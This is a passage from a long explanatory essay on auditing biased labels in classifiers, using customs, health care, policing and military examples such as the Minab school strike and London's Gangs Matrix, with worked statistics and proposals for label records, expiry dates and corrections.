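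Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others. It might be adapted to customs if travellers reach officers at random and officer A searches 30% of them while officer B searches 10%. The auditor ranks the people officer A searched by the model's score and keeps the top third, which is 10% of officer A's travellers. If this third contains more smugglers than officer B found in the same number of searches, the model's ranking was better than officer B's choices. The comparison requires no guesses about unsearched people, but it can't count smugglers whom the model would have flagged and officer A let through.

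### Changing the label and nothing else

An auditor can learn a great deal from a second recorded outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies hospital software that picks patients for extra care by predicting their costs, the same software Jacobs and Wallach use as an example. The researchers had its inputs, scores and label (costs in the following year), along with health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

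The model looked fair when tested against its own label, cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But it looked unfair when tested against health, because at the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underrate how ill Black patients were.

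Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. None used race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the people in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions reduced accuracy on costs, as the top group's share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

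Human review corrected little of this. Doctors could decide whom to enrol after seeing the score, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The study shows most clearly that the label can determine who is flagged, but it comes from health care, where a better label was already in the records. Even that label may be imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. In the customs example, training on true labels would cut the ratio between the two groups from 10 to 2.7, but customs would first have to collect those labels.

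### Asking new annotators who lack the original context

When no reference outcome exists, an auditor can have other people relabel the same material. The auditor needs the original frames or files, and must hide the first label, the case notes and the suspected cue from the new labelers. In the airport example, a second team might receive the files of 1,000 cash payers and 1,000 card payers with the payment details removed. If the team gives the label to 2% of each group, the original gap between the groups depended on the payment details or on something else that only the first analysts knew.

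Disagreement between the two teams doesn't prove that the first labels were wrong, because the first analysts may have had a police tip that never reached the file. High agreement, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, may reflect only a habit that both teams share. Both teams also have to answer the same question. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that models' judgements depend on whether their labels record facts or judgements, so a team asked "did this person pay in cash?" can't check the labels of a team asked "is this person suspicious?"

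*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes the most thorough recent review of this kind. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned pages from American tobacco lawsuits, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. They found that 10.5% of all labels were wrong, as were 31% of the "letter" labels. An earlier check of 16,000 pages had found an error rate almost one percentage point lower, perhaps because reviewers notice some patterns only after seeing a whole category.

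The reviewers received batches of pages from one category and had to say whether each page belonged there. They therefore knew each page's existing label, which may have made them too ready to accept it. No review on this scale seems to be public for a police, border or military classifier.

### Why software misses errors that annotators share

Reviewing every label is slow, so developers often use software to look for mistakes. A common method, confident learning, trains a model on the labels and flags cases where the model's prediction conflicts with the label. This works when errors are scattered, but if the labels share an error, the model will reproduce it and the method won't flag it.

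Suppose the airport model has only the payment method to go on, so it gives cash payers a 10% chance of being labelled "suspect" and card payers 1%. In its basic form, confident learning calculates the average probability that the model gives each label among the cases that already carry it. For "suspect" that average is

(200 × 10% + 80 × 1%) / 280 = 7.4%,

and for "not suspect" it is 97.3%. The software questions a label when the case falls below that label's average and reaches the other label's average.

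A cash payer labelled "suspect" has a probability of 10%, which is above 7.4%, so the software accepts all 180 wrong labels in that group. It flags all 80 "suspect" labels on card payers, including the six that are right, and the "not suspect" labels on the other 1,800 cash payers. A developer who changed every flagged label would end up with a file in which every cash payer is labelled "suspect" and nobody else is.

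Larson and Leach saw a milder version of this with real labels. Human reviewers had found that 11.8% of the labels in the test portion of their collection were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven models, estimated between 2% and 6%, and it flagged fewer than a quarter of the labels that reviewers had rejected. The most accurate model found the fewest. Many of the errors were systematic; of the letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% became memos. The collection also contains several hundred placeholder pages reading "image not available", most of them mislabelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 pages that carried a different label.

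The problem also affects image labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods for finding errors in the boxes drawn around objects in pictures. All of them struggled with real errors, although earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on artificial ones. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns scientific data copied from published papers, explains that once a systematic error is in the majority, no purely statistical detector can distinguish it from the truth, so someone has to find out where the values came from. For a security label, this means tracing it to the analyst.

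### Altering one cue and watching the score

An auditor who can run the model can test how much it relies on a cue by changing only that cue and comparing the scores before and after. For example, the auditor can change "cash" to "card" in each cash payer's record. With images, the auditor can paint out an object or replace a man's loose coat with a tight one.

If the average score falls from 10% to 1%, the model relies heavily on payment. A perfect model would also lower its estimate, from 2% to 0.75%, so the fall alone isn't evidence of a mistake. Only a reference outcome can show how much reliance is justified. Altered records, such as a card payment with no card number, may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to them may mean little.

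Larson and Leach used this kind of test to find an unintended cue, the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only information about the codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they erased the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Drone footage could contain similar clues, such as an on-screen caption that reveals which unit was filming, though this is an inference.

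Testing the model on material from a different source can also expose such cues. Models that used only the page image lost up to 28 points on documents from outside the tobacco archive, while models that used the text lost 3 or 4.

### Why deleting the cue often fails

A small change in the score doesn't show that a model is free of an inherited proxy, because other features may reveal the same cue. For the same reason, removing the payment column and retraining the model may have little effect.

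Suppose 90% of cash payers and 10% of card payers bought their tickets at a travel agent's counter. Suppose the same percentages bought them in the last two days before departure, and that the two habits are unrelated within each group. The analysts have labelled people only by how they paid. Without the payment column, the model's data contain three kinds of traveller, those with both habits, one habit or neither.

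| Counter purchase and late purchase | Cash payers | Card payers | Labelled "suspect" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,620 | 80 | 162.8 | 9.6% |
| One of the two | 360 | 1,440 | 50.4 | 2.8% |
| Neither | 20 | 6,480 | 66.8 | 1.0% |

The third column of figures is 10% of the cash payers plus 1% of the card payers in each row, and the score is that figure divided by the number of travellers in the row. People with both habits score more than nine times as high as people with neither, so two harmless columns are enough to restore nearly all of the original ratio. Cash payers still average 8.3% and card payers 1.4%, although a developer could truthfully tell a court that the model doesn't use payment method.

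An auditor can check for this without running the model by training a second model to predict the deleted cue from the remaining features. Here, guessing "cash" for everyone with both habits would be right 95% of the time and would identify 81% of cash payers. If the cue is that easy to predict, the remaining features still contain most of its information.

In the tobacco documents, a classifier could identify the category 42% of the time from the position, size and number of the stamped codes, without reading their digits. A classifier given only the files' names was right 69% of the time. Blacking out the digits on the pages would therefore have left much of the cue in place.

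Deleting a feature can still be the right choice. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examine models that predict arrests as a substitute for crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences. They may therefore be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Their general rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is related to the label and to the true outcome in opposite directions.

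One test of this idea used a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. A model with 128 inputs, excluding past costs and demographic details, identified more high-need patients than a model with all 150, even though both were trained to predict costs. It also selected more Black patients for enrollment.

Payment method in the airport example does not meet their condition, because paying cash is positively related to both the label and the truth. If payment method were deleted and no other column revealed it, everyone would score 2.8%. By squared error, that is closer to the true rates than 10% and 1% are, but the model would no longer rank cash payers above card payers, even though their true rate is higher. Correcting the labels would preserve that ranking.

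### Checking whether the annotator predicts the label

If two analysts receive similar cases and label them differently, the labels depend partly on the analyst. Testing for this requires the annotation log and, ideally, random assignment of cases. For example, two airport analysts might each receive 1,000 randomly assigned travellers who paid cash. One flags 150 and the other flags 50. About 20 travellers in each group are smuggling, so the analysts' habits explain nearly all of the difference.

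The test can't show which analyst is closer to the truth, and it misses any rule that both analysts follow. If cases are not assigned at random, a difference between the analysts may reflect a real difference in their cases, since the night-shift analyst may see different travellers.

*The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in ratings of recorded traffic stops in Los Angeles. Its 27 annotators judged how respectful officers and drivers had been. Five had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or jailed, and 20 had done neither. Membership of these groups was the only significant predictor of ratings among traits that included age, gender and race. However, the result for ratings of drivers was barely significant, and one group had only two people, so it is hard to separate the effect of their experience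 from their personal habits.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error: ambiguous cases, an annotator's lasting tendencies, and an annotator's inconsistency. An auditor can separate these by giving several analysts the same cases, then giving each analyst a few of them again some weeks later.

### Hit-rate and threshold tests

Outsiders can often run tests using only search statistics. The benchmark test compares how often officers search each group. Officers search cash payers ten times as often as others, which suggests bias against them. But cash payers may differ in a relevant way that is missing from the statistics, such as giving evasive answers.

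The hit-rate test, also called the outcome test, compares how often those searches succeed. If officers were searching cash payers on weaker evidence, one might expect a lower hit rate for them. The actual rates are 10% for cash and 7.5% for card, which suggests the opposite. (With only 26 finds in total, chance alone could easily produce this difference.)

Even with unlimited data, hit rates can mislead, because they average everyone whom officers searched. Bias depends on the threshold, the lowest chance of finding something at which an officer will search. Two very different accounts fit the airport's figures:

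- Officers search anyone with at least a 5% chance of smuggling. Of the 200 cash payers searched, 100 have a 5% chance and 100 have a 15% chance. Of the 80 card payers, 40 have a 5% chance and 40 have a 10% chance.
- Officers search cash payers at a 2% chance but card payers only at 7.5%. Of the cash payers, 150 have a 2% chance and 50 have a 34% chance. All 80 card payers have a 7.5% chance.

Both accounts result in 20 finds among cash payers and six among card payers, even though officers apply one standard to everyone in the first and a much harsher standard to cash payers in the second. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

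A threshold test tries to estimate the thresholds themselves. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes a statistical model that uses search rates and hit rates to infer the thresholds and the distribution of risk in each group. The model has to assume a shape for that distribution. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the answer is sensitive to this assumption and that the data alone cannot determine it.

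Gaebler and Goel propose combining the two simpler tests. They prove that at least one of the tests must be right under a certain condition, so when both agree, their conclusion is correct. The condition is that one group's share of the people at each level of risk either only rises or only falls as risk increases. This tends to hold when officers find both groups about equally hard to judge. It can fail when one group is easier to judge, and the combined test may then find bias where there is none. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on lending, education and criminal justice, and found that it held approximately. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies, it showed widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

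The two tests give conflicting results for the airport, so the combined test is inconclusive. Such conflicts are common. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) compared searches of black and white drivers by 100 police departments in North Carolina. Both tests indicated bias against black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and they conflicted in the other 42.

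Stop records also leave out people officers decided not to stop, and *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) examines how much this can distort estimates of racial disparity in police use of force. These tests all check whether officers apply a double standard, but even if the airport's officers used the same threshold for everyone, they would still search innocent cash payers ten times as often.

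### Inspecting people at random

Random inspection solves the selection problem by checking people regardless of suspicion. It requires the authority to inspect, an inspection that reliably reveals the truth, and selection that is actually random. It also means searching many innocent people.

The number of inspections depends on the question. To confirm that cash payers really are more likely to smuggle, customs has to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 0.75%. The usual formula for the number in each group is

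*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a one in 20 chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With the airport's rates,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.00744) / 0.0125² ≈ 1,360.

Officers would therefore search about 2,720 people and expect to find 27 smugglers among the cash payers and 10 among the card payers. The sample would include two-thirds of the cash payers in the file.

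Showing that the labels overstate smuggling takes far fewer inspections. The labels imply that 10% of cash payers are smuggling, so a random 100 should include about ten smugglers, but the true rate of 2% would produce about two. If officers found four or fewer, the labels would be hard to defend, because the chance of that result is 95% if the rate is 2% and only 2.4% if it is 10%. A sample this small couldn't train a model, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues still recommend collecting true outcomes for a small group, because the data can show which features help predict the true outcome.

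Random inspection fails if officers choose people themselves, as some did at an American airport, or search more thoroughly when they know analysts suspected the person. It is also useless if no inspection can show whether the category applies. Searching a bag can show whether it contains drugs, but not whether its owner sympathises with an armed group.

### Auditing without the model, or after a death

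An auditor can do most of these tests without running the model. But tests that use only labels or search records examine what the model learned from, so the auditor also needs the model's scores to link the results to the model. The last column of the table covers cases where the people concerned have been killed, and its entries are inferred from how each test works.

| Test | What the auditor needs | After a death |
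|---|---|---|
| Reference outcome | Recorded scores and independent facts | Possible only if someone established the person's status independently |
| New annotators | The original frames or files | Possible, but produces a second opinion |
| Altering a cue | The ability to run the model | Possible, but shows reliance and not accuracy |
| Predicting a deleted cue | The features and the deleted cue | Possible |
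| Annotator's identity | The annotation log | Possible |
| Hit rates and thresholds | All searches and their results, by group | Not possible if officials presume that the dead were guilty |
| Random inspection | Authority to inspect, and recorded scores | Possible only for people who are still alive |

An outsider with neither the model nor its scores can still compare hit rates if the agency releases records of the searches that found nothing. New York's stop forms made this comparison possible. The SKYNET team counted how many high-scoring people were already under suspicion, but that count can't replace a reference outcome.

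The selective-labels problem is harder when people die, because the decision destroys the evidence. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, using records of 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, mostly because doctors had limited treatment or another medical crisis had intervened. If a developer labels all 1,429 as unable to recover, the model largely learns to predict when doctors limited treatment. A model trained on strike records would have the same flaw if officials had counted everyone killed as a fighter.

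Shen and colleagues instead had three to five independent experts review each uncertain case and estimate the patient's chance of recovery. They treated the estimates as informed opinion and reported the model's results separately for known and uncertain cases. Models that performed about equally well on the known cases could differ substantially on the uncertain ones, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

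An auditor of strike records could separate the cases in the same way, using reviewers from outside the unit that chose the targets. Suppose a model flagged 100 men who later died in strikes, and investigators independently identified 40 of them. If 25 of those 40 were fighters, the share of fighters among all 100 is between 25%, if none of the other 60 were fighters, and 85%, if all of them were. Expert opinion may suggest where in that range the true share falls, but only new evidence about the 60 can narrow the range.

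## Keeping proxies out when labels are made and stored

Many tests for inherited proxies are attempts to recover information that annotators had but nobody recorded, such as which notes were on the screen. Whoever commissions a dataset can have the software record this information from the start. They can also decide which judgements annotators may make and what happens to labels that are years old. These measures usually take staff time and sometimes make the dataset less useful.

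### What annotators may write

A commissioner can restrict labels to what a second person could check in the same frame, such as "motorcycle turns round" instead of "courier". Commanders may find these labels less useful, because they want to know whether a man is a threat and "man carrying a long object" leaves them to judge that themselves. But if an annotator makes that judgement, the trained classifier repeats the annotator's guess in every later case. Labelling only the object leaves the guess to an officer who knows the situation and whom investigators can question afterwards. The officer can still be wrong, as one was, by the survivor's account, about the vehicle that Maven detected near Barisha.

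A plain description can turn back into a proxy when someone renames it, as when "raised arms" became "aggression" in the trial at Willesden Green. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an August 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same posture as an example of a proxy for surrender.

Some systems need a status label because their purpose is to find forgers or smugglers. The commissioner can limit the label to cases where someone has established the fact, as when a bank confirms that a statement is forged. This leaves far fewer examples, all from people officers chose to check.

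Annotators also need permission to answer "cannot tell", or they will fall back on a cue. This leaves fewer labelled examples, and discarding the doubtful cases can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. Suppose annotators can settle 600 of 1,000 figures in a drone video and mark the other 400 "cannot tell". If the model is right about 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the doubtful ones, its accuracy over all 1,000 is 81%, but a developer who tests only the clear cases will report 95%. The doubtful figures may also have something in common, such as loose clothing, in which case the model is never trained on people who dress that way. It is better to keep these cases, publish their number and let the model return "cannot tell" as well.

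A different drawback of hiding earlier suspicions from annotators is that it can also hide good evidence for them, such as an intercepted call. Annotators can still use that evidence if they label each case twice, first from the picture alone and then with the notes, and keep both answers. If they mark 40 of 200 men as armed the first time and 90 the second, an auditor knows that at least 50 labels depend on the notes and can check those notes first. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure, called sequential unmasking. Labelling twice takes longer, and it works only if file names and captions don't reveal the suspicion.

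### One label, filled in

The earlier template for recording a cue, which used the cold spot as its example, describes each rule of thumb once. Each label also needs its own record. The invented record below is for a rider at the checkpoint from the opening example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Rider 417, checkpoint video, 3 March, 07:42:10 to 07:42:55 |
| Visible label | Motorcycle turns round about 80 metres before the barrier |
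| Status label | Courier: cannot tell |
| Annotator | A-12, a contractor who has not worked with the unit that filmed |
| Labelled | 9 March, 14:05, in 40 seconds |
| Evidence on screen | Video only; software hid the mission name, chat log and earlier label |
| Rule applied | Guide version 3, rule 7: "turns round" means reversing direction before the barrier |
| Earlier suspicion | Analyst 4 wrote "courier" on 3 March because the rider turned back; kept apart from the training labels |
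| Reason for inclusion | The file contains every rider that morning |
| Reference outcome | Random search on 5 March: no message in bags or clothing |
| Review date | Visible label: none. Status label: 3 June |
| Copies | Training set 2, test set 1, checkpoint watch list |
| Corrections | Search result sent to all three on 10 March; watch list has not confirmed |

The search doesn't clear the rider, who could have memorised a message or carried one on another day, so the status remains "cannot tell". The job in the last row is unfinished, so guards who rely on the watch list may still be treating rider 417 as a courier.

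Software can fill in most of these fields by itself. If an annotator needed ten seconds per label for the rest, Project Maven's early goal of a million labels would take about 2,800 extra hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Annotators may also choose "cannot tell" to avoid blame if their names are on the records. Replacing names with codes, and storing the key separately, reduces that worry and still lets an auditor compare annotators.

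### Setting aside some checks for random selection

Random inspections take up staff time that could be spent searching suspects. At the invented airport, officers searched 280 suspects and found 26 smugglers. If they replaced 28 of those searches with searches of travellers whom a computer picked at random from everyone passing through, they would expect to lose 2.6 finds and gain 0.3, which leaves about 24 smugglers caught. The loss would be smaller if officers gave up only the searches based on their weakest suspicions. In return, they would start to collect outcomes for people nobody suspected, although they would need many rounds of such small samples to answer most questions.

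An army can recheck randomly chosen entries on its own target list, even if it can't search randomly chosen people in territory it doesn't control. If analysts rechecked a random 100 of 1,000 entries and found five out of date, they could tell a commander, before the commander used the list, that an estimated 50 of the 1,000 were out of date, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 110.

### Datasheets, and what secrecy allows

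*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets supplied with electronic components. In it, the makers answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses are suitable, who may receive it and who maintains it. Several questions bear directly on rules of thumb, including whether the makers observed the data or inferred them from other data, whether they checked any inferences, whether they kept the raw data, and how they will tell users about corrected labels.

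A buyer who read honest answers to these questions about the checkpoint file would learn that "courier" was one analyst's inference. But a datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so it can't show who labelled rider 417 or which version of the guide applied. The dataset's makers also write the datasheet themselves, and could truthfully describe a database as "regularly updated" even though some entries were ten years old. Records for individual labels supply the missing details. The datasheet can then summarise them by giving the share of labels older than a year, the share marked "cannot tell" and the share with a reference outcome.

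Secrecy is an obstacle to publishing all this, since an enemy who read the labelling rules would learn which behaviour to avoid. But an agency can still keep the documents and show them to an inspector with clearance. Summary counts reveal much less than the rules do. An enemy would probably learn little more from the number of labels that had no independent check than from the public description of the Sequoia contract.

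### What SIPRI and the REAIM commission propose

SIPRI's proposals come from a review of earlier work, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so they are informed opinion rather than trial results. SIPRI concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely from military AI. It recommends using representative datasets and reviewing and testing for bias during development, and limiting use and requiring target verification on the battlefield. It also warns of "data drift", in which a war changes the population described by a model's training data. For example, civilians take new routes and more people have disabilities.

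Representative data would help with one of SIPRI's examples, a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none. It would help less with another, a system that has learned to associate fighters with groups of armed young men and so classifies men hunting or firing into the air at a celebration as fighters. New footage labelled by the same rule would not correct this error.

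SIPRI also advises states to develop the expertise to deal with bias when they buy AI systems. Procurement is a sensible place to start because a buyer can make label records a condition of the contract. A buyer who asks for the annotation log two years later may find that the supplier never kept one. In *Responsible by Design* (September 2025), the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (the REAIM commission) similarly calls for attention to legal and ethical requirements from the design stage onwards. Neither proposal guarantees that stored labels will remain accurate.

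### The school in Minab and the age of a label

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most accounts put the dead at more than 150, at least 120 of them children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

The label came from outdated intelligence about a site, not from a behavioural cue such as posture or a daily routine, and no public evidence shows that anyone had used it to train a model. The case matters to auditors of behavioural labels because any stored judgement can stay on record after the facts behind it have changed.

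The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis based on press reports and satellite images, says that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) nevertheless kept its military code for the building. According to a person familiar with the preliminary findings, cited in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, took the coordinates from the agency's old data.

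An expiry date limits how old such a code can become. Suppose 2% of the sites on a target list change their use each year. An entry that nobody has checked for ten years then has an 18% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but with yearly checks the chance never exceeds 2%. Checking 10,000 sites a year at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, the working time of about three analysts. Real lists can be older. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

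How long a label should stay valid depends on the category. A runway seldom becomes anything else, but an office can change tenants in a month and a phone can change hands in a day. Some events should end a label early. For instance, the Israeli order to leave northern Gaza should have ended any label based on a recent change of address.

A warning that a label has expired is of little use if staff can ignore it. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, but that officials disregarded repeated warnings to verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Stricter software would change an expired label to "unknown" and keep the site off target lists until a named analyst renewed the label. That would slow operations at the start of a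 war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and this block would have delayed strikes on valid targets as well as on the school.

Hurried staff might also renew labels with a click, so each renewal should record which image the analyst looked at and what it showed. The Decoder reports that staff had reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. It also cites the New York Times as saying that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), found that a 2018 satellite image already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both accounts are right, even the old imagery may have shown a school, and the people who used it may have trusted the code without looking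 closely. This is an inference, because nobody has published the image they used.

### A correction that stayed in one tool

In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

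An agency can send corrections to every copy of a label only if it knows where the copies are. To track them, it can give each label a permanent number and require every system that takes a copy to register. The agency then sends each correction to all of those systems and keeps it open until every one confirms it, as in the last row of rider 417's record. Because the analyst who sends a correction may be mistaken, the correction should first mark the label "disputed" and suspend its use. A second analyst can then decide which version is right.

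The list of copies should also include trained models, because correcting a training file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. One bad label among a million will hardly affect a classifier, so a developer can usually wait until the next round of training, but a bad rule that produced 10,000 labels is a reason to retrain at once. Even one wrong entry on a target list needs correcting immediately, because it can lead to a strike.

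The main objection to linking databases is that an intruder who enters one may be able to read or alter the others. Linking would also spread false corrections as quickly as true ones. Sending only the label's number and the word "disputed" between systems would limit the first risk, and a record of who sent each correction would help with the second.

### What is known about AI's part

Militaries relied on old site data for targeting before they had AI. The United States reportedly used an outdated map when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. At Minab, the military code had been wrong for about a decade before the strike, and by every published account it came from a database entry made by a person. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March, citing anonymous sources, that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Just Security notes that officials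 also initially thought an AI-assisted tool was unlikely to have caused the error.

AI helped prepare the campaign. According to press reports, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the reports shows that the software proposed the school or assigned its military code.

The dispute is about what the software should have caught. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. According to Erfan's summary, Maven had cut hours of work to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and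 that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than these findings.

Both positions can be accurate, because software may work as designed while its users assume that it checks something it doesn't. A label record would have made that assumption easier to test, because anyone could have looked up when somebody last verified the entry. Palantir has since added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, and the school had been visible online for years. A mismatch should lead to human review rather than automatic removal from the target list, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could add a false school. Neither tool would have found the analyst's 2019 note without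 access to the system that held it.

### The Pentagon inquiry and the UN findings

Most of this account rests on news reports because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Several news outlets reported that a preliminary inquiry in March concluded that American forces were probably responsible. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and officials then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had still not directly accepted blame. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that advisers to the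 defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff not to expect the report, which had been nearly finished for months, to be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. American officials did not reply to the mission's request for information. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, as quoted in Lotz (2026), *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

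The mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had strayed, but it did not find that anyone knew the building was a school. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), it based its finding of a war crime on recklessness, "beyond mere negligence". Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake caused by old records would probably fall short of the intent required by the International Criminal Court's statute. But it treated the failure to verify as a separate breach of the law of war, because a target must be military at the time of the attack. Armed forces therefore have a legal reason to date their labels, in addition to any concern about accuracy.

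### Who is left to do the checking

All of these measures need staff, and the US military has cut many of the people whose job was to prevent and record civilian harm. A 2022 plan set out 133 actions, including building a central data platform. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, and that the platform was on course to start in October 2025. The department's components then stopped funding the platform and lost or reassigned many of the staff. By the end of September 2025 they had not fully met any objective. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays before the cuts. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that reviews were under way but disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law.

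The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten to one. Auditors could have looked for reference outcomes on the platform. Without it they have very little, since Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions.

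The centre has also developed an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were right, and an assistant that drew on the DIA's entry for Minab would have started from the wrong code.

Top commanders had unanimously opposed the cuts when the Pentagon polled them, according to ProPublica reporting described in NHPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). That article and Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) both report that by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. It is hard to know whether a full staff would have saved the school. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike, so the cuts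 may have removed a chance to catch the error. But the wrong code remained in place through 2023 and 2024, when the centre was growing, and one defense official told The Intercept that the department's leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

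## Challenging a label from outside

When an agency has few people checking its labels, errors are more likely to be exposed by the people it has labelled and the journalists, lawyers and regulators who take up their cases. They rarely have the model or its training file, and many don't know whether a label exists. The table lists what they can ask for, from the most basic request to the most ambitious.

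| Aim | What the challenger needs first | What success brings |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a label exists | A reason to ask, and an agency that has to answer | A yes or no |
| See the reasons | Confirmation of the label | The evidence, or an explanation of the score |
| Correct the label | The reasons, and facts that contradict them | A changed entry, ideally in every copy |
| End the system | Evidence of a fault that affects many people | Deletion or redesign for everyone listed |

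Challengers don't always have to pursue these aims in order. One musician helped force London's police to overhaul a list of suspected gang members, despite turning out not to be on it.

### How London's police listed gang members

London's Metropolitan Police began using the Gangs Violence Matrix, usually called the Gangs Matrix, in 2012. Ministers had blamed gangs for the previous year's riots, but no later review confirmed this, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.) Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own list, and the police combined them.

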